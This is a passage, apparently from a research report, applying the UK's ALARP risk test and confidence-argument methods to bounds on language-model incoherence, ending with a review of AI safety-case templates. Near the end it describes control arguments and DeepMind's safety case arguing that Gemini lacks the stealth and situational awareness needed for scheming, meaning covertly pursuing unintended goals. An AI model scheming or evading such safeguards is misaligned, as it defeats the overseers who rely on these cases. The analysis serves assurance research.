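The Court of Appeal set out the test in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a personal-injury claim about whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of a road in the mine. Lord Justice Asquith described a calculation that weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may decline to make that sacrifice only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have.

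The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, interprets this as a bias towards safety. A measure that costs £3 for every £1 of harm it prevents would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but an operator under this test may have to adopt it. HSE calls the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit the disproportion factor and has no formula for it. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

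### Three regions of risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE first published this approach for nuclear power stations in 1988, and the 2001 document extends it to other hazards. The operator must reduce an unacceptable risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. People accept a tolerable risk in return for some benefit, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is comparable to those that people ignore in daily life. HSE doesn't usually press for further action on these risks, but operators must still take any reasonably practicable measures to reduce them.

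| Boundary | Applies to | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above | Death of a member of the public exposed in society's wider interest | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unacceptable above | An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | Death of a worker or member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 |

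HSE describes these figures as guidelines, and the upper limits rarely decide a case. Even in construction, a worker's annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, roughly a twentieth of the limit. Most disputes therefore concern the tolerable region, where the operator must show that the risk is ALARP.

### A chemical plant in numbers

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put the probability of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Someone who would certainly die in an explosion therefore has a 1 in 100,000 risk of being killed by one each year. This risk is a hundredth of the limit for workers and a tenth of the limit for the public, so it is in the tolerable region.

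To find out how much the company should spend on eliminating the explosion, HSE multiplies the number of people harmed by the value of preventing each harm, the annual probability and the 25 years:

| Harm | People | Value per person (2003) | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
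| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company should adopt a £50,000 measure that removes the hazard, even though the measure costs five times what it saves and the risk was already within the limits.

A £200,000 measure is harder to judge. It costs 22 times the benefit, but HSE warns that the inputs to such estimates may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the true benefit were three times as large, spending up to about £280,000 could be reasonable, so the company can't reject the measure on this calculation alone.

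### Two separate claims

An ALARP argument has to show that the risk is below a limit and that no reasonably practicable reduction remains. An estimate of the risk supports the first claim, but for the second the operator needs a list of alternatives and a reason for rejecting each one. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, turns the second claim into two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" According to the guidance, operators can seldom answer that nothing more is possible unless they have shut the plant down.

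A developer who proves that the incoherence level exceeds 0.05 in at most 1 per cent of decisions must therefore still show that the risk is ALARP, even if everybody agrees that these are the right limits. The risk is not ALARP if a few hundred pounds' worth of extra queries would halve the remaining harm.

Whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable can change over time. HSE expects operators to review tolerable risks periodically, in case somebody has found a better way to reduce them. For example, Dragonevskiy's method of training models against a simulated bettor dates from autumn 2026, so anyone reviewing a safety case written that summer should consider it.

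### From incoherence to harm

ALARP applies to the risk of harm, and two contradictory numbers do no harm by themselves. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress that hazards lie in a system's environment, so nobody can judge a component's safety without knowing where it will operate. By their account, no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault, and those for the Boeing 737 MAX did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a developer could measure incoherence perfectly and still misjudge the harm it causes.

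The hospital from the theory section can illustrate the link. We can treat the £2 million of harm from skipping the pharmacist's check on an unsafe drug order as one death. The remaining figures are also invented. The hospital processes 1,000 orders a day, and the software waives the check for 80 per cent of them. The developer needs evidence for each step from a contradiction to a death:

1. In one order in 1,000, the software waives the check only because of the wording of the question. Another wording in the event set would have sent the order to a pharmacist.
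2. One in 2,000 of these orders is unsafe.
3. Nobody notices the mistake in time, and the patient dies.

Together, these steps imply one death per 2 million orders, or about one every five and a half years. The expected harm is £365,000 a year.

A reviewer might begin by questioning the second step. If the developer took the one-in-2,000 figure from records of all orders, it may be too low for orders on which the model contradicts itself. In Potash's tests, contradictions often accompanied errors, and difficult orders may be more likely both to produce contradictions and to be unsafe. If unsafe orders were five times as common among those that produce contradictions, the expected harm would be five times as large.

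An average patient, with 20 orders a year, has an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, well within the tolerable region. But HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people, including the person most exposed to the hazard. For a patient with 200 orders a year, the risk is 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public. That limit is meant to cover all hazards together, while this estimate covers only incoherence, so the hospital can't yet claim that the risk is below the limit.

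### Choosing between remedies

Next, the developer lists the available remedies, with the harm each would prevent and its cost. HSE compares each option with the present situation, which we can take to be the software running without any remedy:

| Remedy | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in two wordings and waive the check only if both answers allow it | £292,000 | £20,000 | 0.07 |
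| Train the model to avoid contradictions, and retest it | £182,500 | £600,000 | 3.3 |
| Both of these | £328,500 | £620,000 | 1.9 |
| Have a pharmacist check every order | £365,000 | £5,840,000 | 16 |

In this example, asking twice prevents 80 per cent of the harm and reduces the risk for the most exposed patient to 1 in 50,000. It costs far less than it saves, so the hospital cannot justify leaving it out.

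Whether the hospital must also retrain the model depends on the starting point for the comparison. Once the software asks twice, training prevents only another £36,500 of harm a year and costs 16 times as much, which the hospital could call grossly disproportionate. But HSE requires the option or combination with the lowest remaining risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. Compared with the present situation, the two remedies together cost 1.9 times their benefit, below even the factor of 2 that HSE's nuclear inspectors start from for low risks to the public. On that reading, the hospital has to do both. A reviewer should watch for developers who install a cheap remedy first and only then assess the more expensive ones.

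A pharmacist's check on every order costs 16 times its benefit, so the hospital might reject it using a disproportion factor of 10. But if the harm has been underestimated threefold, the check would pass that test. The table also understates the benefit, because pharmacists would catch unsafe orders that the model consistently misjudges, and HSE counts every benefit of a measure. HSE also does not accept cost-benefit analysis as an argument against established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If checking every order is good practice in hospitals, the cost is irrelevant until the developer has shown that the software is at least as safe.

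The legal test behind these calculations may also change. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, notes that Edwards was not a criminal case and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the court in the later case Baker v Quantum called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. In November 2025, a government review of nuclear regulation recommended new legislation that would instead require measures proportionate to the risk. The government has said it will carry out all the recommendations by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, but it has given little detail, according to Dalton Nuclear Institute's *A radical reset*. If the new test required only measures that cost no more than they save, the hospital would have to ask twice but not retrain the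 model. A developer should therefore state which test the safety case uses.

### When nobody can estimate the risk

The hospital calculation needed a probability for every step, and developers will often have no data for some steps. HSE responds to uncertainty by making more cautious assumptions. If the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE's assessors assume the event will happen and concentrate on the consequences. A hospital that didn't know how many of the contradictory orders were unsafe would have to treat them all as unsafe and send every one it detected to a pharmacist.

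British rules on hazardous substances offer a closer parallel. Regulators often can't tell how likely a given amount of a chemical in the air is to cause cancer or asthma, so they limit exposure instead of risk. In 2001, the rules set two kinds of limit. An exposure standard applied to substances with a level at which the risk to health was judged minimal. For substances with no known safe level, employers had to keep exposure below a maximum limit, and as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

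A tolerance for incoherence could work like the maximum limit. The developer would have to meet ε and q and reduce contradictions further where practicable, but would not have to calculate how many people each contradiction might harm. But the chemical limits have a much firmer basis. One committee reviewed the scientific evidence and another weighed health against cost. Both included representatives of employers and employees, and the public could comment before the limits took effect. Toxicologists could also start from doses that had produced no visible harm and add a safety factor. There is hardly any evidence of how much harm a given level of incoherence causes in a real system.

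### Harm without an upper limit

Feakins and colleagues consider a model that has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of which appears to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because the person responsible for the risk can decide to deploy the model once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

The calculation doesn't support this if the harm is infinite. Any reduction in its probability then has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost is disproportionate and the developer can never stop reducing the risk. Giving the catastrophe a finite value avoids the problem, but the choice of value determines the answer. If the harm is valued at £10 trillion, reducing its probability by one in a million is worth £10 million. If it is valued at £1,000 trillion, the same reduction is worth £1 billion.

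In such cases, HSE instead holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely. Such a risk is unacceptable, so no argument about cost can justify it. The proposal by Feakins and colleagues is more convincing for a system with a defined use, where the developer can put an upper limit on the harm. They themselves call for context-specific assessments.

### Missing standards and convenient calculations

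Most operators never do a calculation like the hospital's, because HSE accepts established good practice as enough for ordinary hazards. Developers of advanced AI rarely have that option. Feakins and colleagues point out that other industries derive their safety requirements from regulations and standards that advanced AI does not yet have.

That gap makes an ALARP argument harder to write, but ALARP still applies. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* explains that the detailed guidance is for cases where good practice is not yet established or a disaster is possible. HSE also looks for good practice in comparable activities, and the task an AI system takes over may already have good practice of its own, as with the pharmacist's check. A developer can't justify not testing for incoherence on the grounds that competitors don't test for it either, because HSE does not assume that a universal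 practice is a good one.

A developer could also use cost as an excuse for leaving a known fault in place. Suppose tests show that the hospital's model contradicts itself whenever a dose is in micrograms. The developer estimates the harm at £1,000 a year and the cost of retraining at £50,000, and leaves the fault alone. Under HSE's rules, a cost-benefit analysis can't be the whole argument, can't excuse evidently poor engineering and can't take into account whether the company is able to pay. The developer would also have to explain why the software doesn't simply send all microgram doses to a pharmacist.

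These rules work because HSE can reject a safety case and stop the work. AI developers often set their own limits and judge their own costs. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that, without democratically agreed thresholds, AI technologists decide how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because terms such as "acceptable" risk were vague and left to the company's discretion. Who should set the limits is unsettled even in the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that the government do so instead of the regulators. If a developer chooses its own ε and q, a reviewer should ask for the reasons for those values before looking at any test results.

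### Other rules for accepting a risk

A simpler rule would accept a system if it is no worse than the one it replaces. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI developers assess marginal risk (the difference in risk from a baseline) but choose different baselines, including human performance.

Suppose pharmacists who check every order let through one fatal mistake in a million orders, while the software's mistakes of all kinds cause one death in 1.5 million. The software passes, and the hospital doesn't need to put a price on a life. It can compare the pharmacists with the software by having both judge the same orders, although counting such rare deaths would take a very large sample. But the rule doesn't require the hospital to ask the model twice, which would prevent most of the deaths from incoherence for £20,000 a year.

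The baseline can also drift. A developer might promise that each version of a model will be no more incoherent than the last, allowing 10 per cent for test error. After five versions, incoherence could be 61 per cent higher without the developer ever having broken the promise.

Another possible rule is to require the best available technology regardless of cost. HSE objects that this would force furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines. Applied to incoherence, the same rule would require a help desk to retrain its model to prevent contradictions that cost a few pence each.

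A comparison with the current system can still be useful within an ALARP argument. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, and compares a complex model with the alternatives using both this risk and the expected benefits. The hospital could require the software to be at least as safe as its pharmacists, then apply ALARP to the remaining risk.

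## Industrial precedent: arguments for confidence in a claim

An ALARP argument fails if its estimate of the harm depends on a false claim, such as the claim that the incoherence level exceeds ε in at most 0.1 per cent of decisions. Safety engineers therefore also have to ask how confident they can be in such a claim. Some write a second argument to justify their confidence, and since the 1990s researchers have also tried to calculate that confidence.

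### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the problem to judging a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20. The resulting 95 per cent measures how far to trust the forecaster, and is separate from the forecast itself. The two remain separate even when the forecast is a probability, as a claimed exceedance rate is.

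Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a probability internal if it is part of the claim the argument has to support, and external if it expresses how strongly assessors believe the claim. An external figure seems redundant to them when the claim already includes a confidence level, as the publisher's does. But the publisher's 95 per cent accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample, so assessors still have to judge everything else that could make the claim false.

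The 95 per cent describes only how rarely a model above the limit would pass the test, so strictly it isn't a degree of belief either. To turn it into one, assessors need a prior belief about the exceedance rate, q. If they start by treating all rates from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, 3,000 clean decisions give them 95 per cent confidence that q is at most 0.1 per cent. The same test gives 78 per cent confidence in a limit of 0.05 per cent and 99.8 per cent in a limit of 0.2 per cent. A developer can therefore gain confidence by claiming a higher limit, without running another test.

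### A separate argument for confidence

A safety case can become hard to follow if it mixes reasons why the system is safe with reasons to trust the evidence. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) found that people writing such mixed arguments tend to include anything that might be relevant to safety, which makes the arguments long and rambling and their gaps easy to miss. They propose two linked arguments instead. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting each link in the safety argument.

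They attach these reasons at marked places called assurance claim points, which can be on an inference, a piece of context or a piece of evidence. The publisher's safety argument would have at least one of each:

| Link | What the publisher asserts | What the confidence argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 3,000 clean test decisions support the limit on q | The software computed the incoherence level correctly, and the test resembles real use |
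| Context | The event set has three statements and two question templates | No other statement or wording can change whether a leaflet is released |
| Inference | If large contradictions are rare, few false claims get through because of how the software words its questions | The threshold is in the right place, and ε is small enough for the harm at stake |

At each point, the developer has to give grounds for the assertion, identify what is still unknown, and show that the remaining gaps, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, are acceptable. A developer can justify leaving a gap open by arguing that filling it would be unlikely to reveal evidence against the assertion, or that the gap hardly affects the rest of the safety argument.

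In one example, the word processor used for an insulin pump's design document might have corrupted it, but nobody has reported such faults, and tests on the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy. A patient might also alter the pump so that the document no longer describes it. The developer can argue that the pump's own checks would probably detect the tampering and sound an alarm.

Suppose the publisher's test covered the two templates but not the questions that editors write themselves. The developer could test a sample of those questions, or change the software so that editors can use only the templates. Hawkins and colleagues recommend spending effort on a gap in proportion to the risk it creates, which resembles the ALARP test. Blocking the editors' own questions may take much less effort than testing them.

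Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, warn that the method may produce complex confidence arguments. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a developer of a large system may be unable to cover every link, and suggest starting with those that contribute most to reducing risk. They also leave calculating confidence to people who think numbers would help.

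### Logic before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after the argument is logically valid and has no unanswered defeaters. They aim for a conclusion so well supported that no credible new information would change it.

Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own argument because they want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the team first attack its own case, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking what the most likely reason is. Colleagues who didn't work on the case would attack it next, and then outsiders. The paper cites a missile defence system in which an external review discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

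Once the argument has survived these challenges, assessors judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, and can then put a probability on their confidence. They also have to list the residual doubts and assess the risk each one poses. Bloomfield and Rushby set no limit on how many negligible doubts a case may contain. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but minor doubts can add up, so ten might be fine and 100 might not. The developer has to remove or reduce any doubt that poses a significant risk.

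This sorting is difficult when nobody knows what the doubt is about. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem with cyberattacks of a kind not yet invented, whose likelihood and damage nobody can estimate. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that the system remains safe when the unexpected happens. A coherence claim has the same weakness, because the event set may lack a statement that nobody has thought to include. In the hospital example, a pharmacist's check would provide resilience.

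### Weighing a coherence test

Assessors can be very confident in a claim after seeing the evidence mainly because they were already confident before. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with invented figures in which a program is 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing and 99.5 per cent likely after it passes. The test adds little because a faulty program would also pass it a third of the time.

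One way to isolate what the evidence adds is to ask how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The logarithm of this ratio is known as Good's measure. Suppose the publisher claims that q is at most 0.1 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the true rate be 0.02 per cent if the claim is true and 0.2 per cent if it is false. The last column gives the confidence of an assessor who began at 50 per cent:

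| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clean decisions | 94% | 55% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 3,000 clean decisions | 55% | 0.25% | 220 | 99.6% |
| 3,000 clean decisions, with a 10% chance that the test can't detect exceedances | 59% | 10% | 5.8 | 85% |

The short test is almost useless for this claim, because a model that breaks the limit would pass it more than half the time. The long test is strong evidence, but only if it can detect exceedances. The last row includes a 10 per cent chance that a flaw in the test hides all of them. For example, the test software might put all the related questions in a single query when the live system sends them separately. The ratio then cannot exceed 10, even after a million clean decisions.

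At that point, checking the test is more useful than extending it. The developer could give the test software answers with known contradictions and see whether it reports them. Bloomfield and Rushby find a similar effect in their example. If the developers first confirm that the specification is clear enough to test against, the probability that a faulty program passes falls from 33 to 13 per cent.

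The required ratio is a matter of judgement. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold, presumably because the right one depends on what is at stake. An assessor should choose a threshold before seeing the results, for the same reason that the developer should fix ε in advance.

### Adding up the doubts

A safety case contains many claims, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. The earlier versions of Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining confidence in the components. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each component, which is correct if they are independent. The other rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts, like the bound on chains of inferences in the theory section,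 holds however the components are related.

They applied both rules to part of a safety case for an AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The main claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rested on three narrower ones, which were that the developer could detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days, and shut the model down within one day. Each narrower claim had its own evidence and side-claim, and a further side-claim linked the three, making seven components in all. With their illustrative figures, the product rule gave a confidence of about 20 per cent and the sum of doubts gave zero.

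Barrett and colleagues then calculated what it would take to reach 95 per cent. If all seven components are equally credible, each needs a confidence of about 99.3 per cent under either rule:

> Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
>
> Sum of doubts: 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.9929

They expect such confidence to be extremely hard to achieve, and this was only part of a much larger case. With 95 per cent confidence in each component, overall confidence would be 70 per cent under the product rule and 65 per cent under the sum of doubts.

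Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both give very low values for any large argument and take almost no account of why a claim has several others beneath it. In their new method, the rule depends on that reason. The table applies different rules to three claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| How the three claims support the one above | Rule | Result |
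|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and they may be related in any way | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures can therefore give anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent, so a reviewer should check the reason for choosing a rule before looking at the result. For the cyberattack example, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product rule was right after all. The model goes offline in time only if detection, revision and shutdown all succeed, and the original estimates for the later steps were already conditional on the earlier ones succeeding.

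Their new method is of limited help for a coherence claim because it still multiplies the result by the confidence in each side-claim. The inference from a sample needs at least four side-claims, one for each assumption behind the sampling calculation, for example that the test resembles real use. With 95 per cent confidence from the sample and 97 per cent in each of four side-claims, the product is only 84 per cent.

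To reach 95 per cent confidence overall, the developer needs about 99 per cent in each of the five parts of the argument. This is easy for the sample, which needs 4,603 clean decisions instead of 2,995, but more decisions can't give 99 per cent confidence that the test resembles real use. Multiplying the five figures gives a conservative estimate of confidence in the claim, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it fails.

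### When a second line of evidence helps

Multiplying doubts is attractive because it makes confidence rise quickly. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent.

The result depends on the two methods being independent. If assessors are only 90 per cent confident that the methods are different enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and get just under 90 per cent. That is less than the 95 per cent confidence from testing alone, which can't be right, since adding the analysis doesn't make the tests worse. Their formula leaves out the case in which the methods overlap. The tests still provide 95 per cent confidence in that case, so a fairer figure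 would be 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

Shared assumptions can cause a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose the publisher's own test leaves a doubt of 5 per cent about its coherence claim, and an outside laboratory's test leaves 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a combined doubt of 0.5 per cent. But both testers used the publisher's event set, and 4 percentage points of each doubt come from the possibility that this set is incomplete. If it is, both tests are wrong. The combined doubt is then about 4.1 per cent, eight times the multiplied figure and hardly better than the publisher's test alone.

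Hawkins and colleagues recommend looking for such shared weaknesses across the whole confidence argument, because they don't show up when an assessor examines one link at a time. An assessor can ask how surprising a second result would be to someone who already knows the first. Suppose an assessor is 75 per cent confident after the first test. If the developer repeats the same questions, another clean result is almost certain whether or not the claim is true. If the probability of that result is 99 per cent, it can raise confidence to at most 76 per cent. If an outside team writes its own statements and the assessor puts the chance of a clean result at 80 per cent, that result could raise confidence to as high as 94 per cent.

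The best second test of coherence would have its own event set, wordings and measuring software. Monitoring after release also adds evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to revise confidence while a system is running. But a monitor that uses the original event set isn't independent of the original test.

### What doubt does to the bound

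A low exceedance rate offers little protection if the claim about it may be false. Let x be the doubt about the claim that the rate is at most q. If the claim is true, the chance that the next decision exceeds the tolerance is at most q. If it is false, the chance could be anything up to 1. Averaging the two cases gives an upper limit of

> (1 − x) × q + x × 1 = q + x − qx.

For q = 0.001 and x = 0.05, the limit is 0.05095, or 5.1 per cent. The doubt, x, contributes about fifty times as much as the rate, q. Halving q would lower the limit only from 5.10 to 5.05 per cent, while halving x would lower it to 2.6 per cent. In the hospital example, where an exceedance can cost £2 million, including the doubt raises the limit on this part of the average loss from £2,000 to about £102,000 per decision.

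The calculation is a special case of a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby take from a 2018 guide by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The formula averages the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong. Setting the second risk to 1 assumes the worst case, which is often much too pessimistic. If the only doubt is that the sample was lucky, the true rate is probably just above 0.1 per cent even if the argument is wrong. After 3,000 clean decisions, assessors who began by treating all rates as equally likely would put the chance of an exceedance in the next decision at about 0.03 per cent.

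Doubts about the argument itself are more serious, because they don't limit the rate in this way. If the test software hid contradictions, the 3,000 clean decisions are not evidence, and the developer can rely only on what is known about similar models. Jev exceeded a level of 0.05 in 19 per cent of the pairs that Li, He and Li tested. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, and the rate would then be 19 per cent, the overall chance of a contradiction is about 1 per cent, still ten times the claimed limit. A developer who claims a very low q should therefore also state how high the rate could be if the argument fails.

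### The dispute over numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, doubt that anyone should base a decision on such calculations. They examined twelve proposed techniques at NASA, only two of which came with any empirical assessment. Most proposers had shown one example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could and changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found at least one case with an implausible result.

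Some techniques give high overall confidence despite a weak claim if many other claims are strong. Averaging 19 claims at 95 per cent confidence with one at 5 per cent gives 90.5 per cent, even if the weak claim is essential. The average can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95 per cent each raises the average to 90.9 per cent. With another technique, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

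Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject these arguments before any calculation, because nobody could accept a claim as true with 5 or 0.01 per cent confidence in it. They also multiply by the confidence in the side-claim, so doubt about the list of hazards reduces the result proportionally. They consider the splitting example contrived because, if a developer divides a test campaign into ten smaller ones, each deserves less confidence than the whole, so the average shouldn't jump.

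This answers the extreme cases better than the moderate ones. Assessors might accept a claim as true at 75 per cent confidence, and averaging it with 19 others at 95 per cent gives 94 per cent. But if the weak claim is that the event set is complete, the coherence argument deserves no more than 75 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's method avoids this error only if the assessor enters the completeness claim as a side-claim, or as one of several claims that are all needed.

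The reply also doesn't answer the broader objection that nobody has shown the results to be trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies, which a better set of formulas doesn't provide. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, regard logic and the search for defeaters as the main tests of a safety case. They use numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide where more work would help.

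Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of these methods and one a positive view. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) respond with a method in which assessors express their confidence in vague but familiar words, which the software represents as fuzzy sets. But words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, in which managers trusted a numerical risk estimate over their engineers' worries about seals in cold weather.

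Even a sound formula needs credible inputs, and the human assessors who supply them often disagree. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the assessors with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing a different expert and revising its estimate after seeing the others'. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this panel was better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate the probability that various defeaters held. Its estimates were similar across ten runs, with standard deviations between 4 and 7 percentage points.

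Such agreement shows that the method is repeatable, but the answers could still be consistently wrong. For a coherence claim, the approach would also be partly circular, because confidence in one language model's probabilities would depend on another's. A developer who uses such a panel should at least also ask it about the negation of each defeater and check that the two probabilities add up to 1.

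## Published AI safety-case templates and an external review of one

Developers can start an AI model's safety case from a published template, which outlines claims and arguments for them to fill in with evidence. The templates differ in what counts as safe enough. Some would be weaker without a claim about coherence, which would serve no purpose in others.

### Arguments from inability and from trust

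One of the first frameworks, *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024), describes four types of argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model can't cause one. A control argument relies on safeguards that would stop the model even if it tried. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause a catastrophe and argues that it won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

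A bound on incoherence adds little to an inability argument, because if a model can't plan a cyberattack, it doesn't matter whether its probabilities are consistent. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute developed a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks (Goemans and colleagues, 2024). It divides the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills into narrower claims, which the developer supports by testing what the model can do. Feakins and colleagues criticise one step for using test evidence to directly support the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

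In 2025, Google DeepMind used an inability argument to address scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument, whose top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if its goals were wrong. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

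### Thresholds and comparisons

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies, most of them on safety cases for AI. They found that authors often claim a system is no worse than a baseline without setting a numerical limit or asking whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe. In response, they offer four reusable patterns, which the table compares with DeepMind's case. The last column suggests where a developer could add a bound on incoherence, and does not come from either source.

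| Approach | The system is acceptable if | ALARP | Confidence | Place for a bound on incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Its failure rate is below a threshold after fixes | Not required, though risk should keep falling | Confidence interval for the failure rate | A limit on the contradictions testers discover |
| Marginal risk | It is no worse than an accepted comparator, within a set margin | Not required | Confidence level for the comparison | One of the measures compared |
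| Continuous evolution | It is not significantly worse than the previous version | Not required | Significance tests and alert limits | A measure tracked from version to version |
| Threshold comparison | It meets the relevant thresholds | Not required | Uncertainty carried through to the combined result | One of the thresholds |
| DeepMind's inability case | The model lacks stealth or situational awareness | No risk-reduction targets | No assessment | A check on any model that grades the tests |

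A developer in Britain would have to add an ALARP argument to any of these.

Lee and colleagues illustrate threshold-based acceptance with a system that an organisation accepts because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. Suppose the score is a credence supplied by a language model. If the incoherence level is at most 0.05, the nearest coherent credence is at most 0.23 and the decision stands, but if the level can reach 0.10, that credence could be 0.28 and the system would fail. The tolerance for incoherence can therefore be no higher than 0.07, the distance between the score and the limit.

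When there are several thresholds, the developer has to state in advance how to combine them. A bound on incoherence is useful only if good results elsewhere can't offset a breach, so an average would be a poor choice. For example, a model at 1.8 times the limit for incoherence and half the limit for each of two other measures would average 0.93 times the limit and pass.

### A tender system with a limit on inconsistency

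Lee and colleagues apply their marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system for judging government tenders. Two people normally score each bid independently, and the pilot replaces one of them with GPT-4o. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the claim is only that a person and the AI together do at least as well as two people. In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0 per cent for two people and 2.8 per cent for a person and the AI, against a limit of 5 per cent.

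It isn't clear whether the 5 per cent limit applies to the difference between the two processes, −0.2 percentage points, or to the 2.8 per cent itself, because it is compared with each in different places. If it applies to the difference, the AI and its human partner could disagree by up to 8 per cent and still pass, although two people disagree by only 3 per cent. If it applies to the 2.8 per cent, they would fail above 5 per cent.

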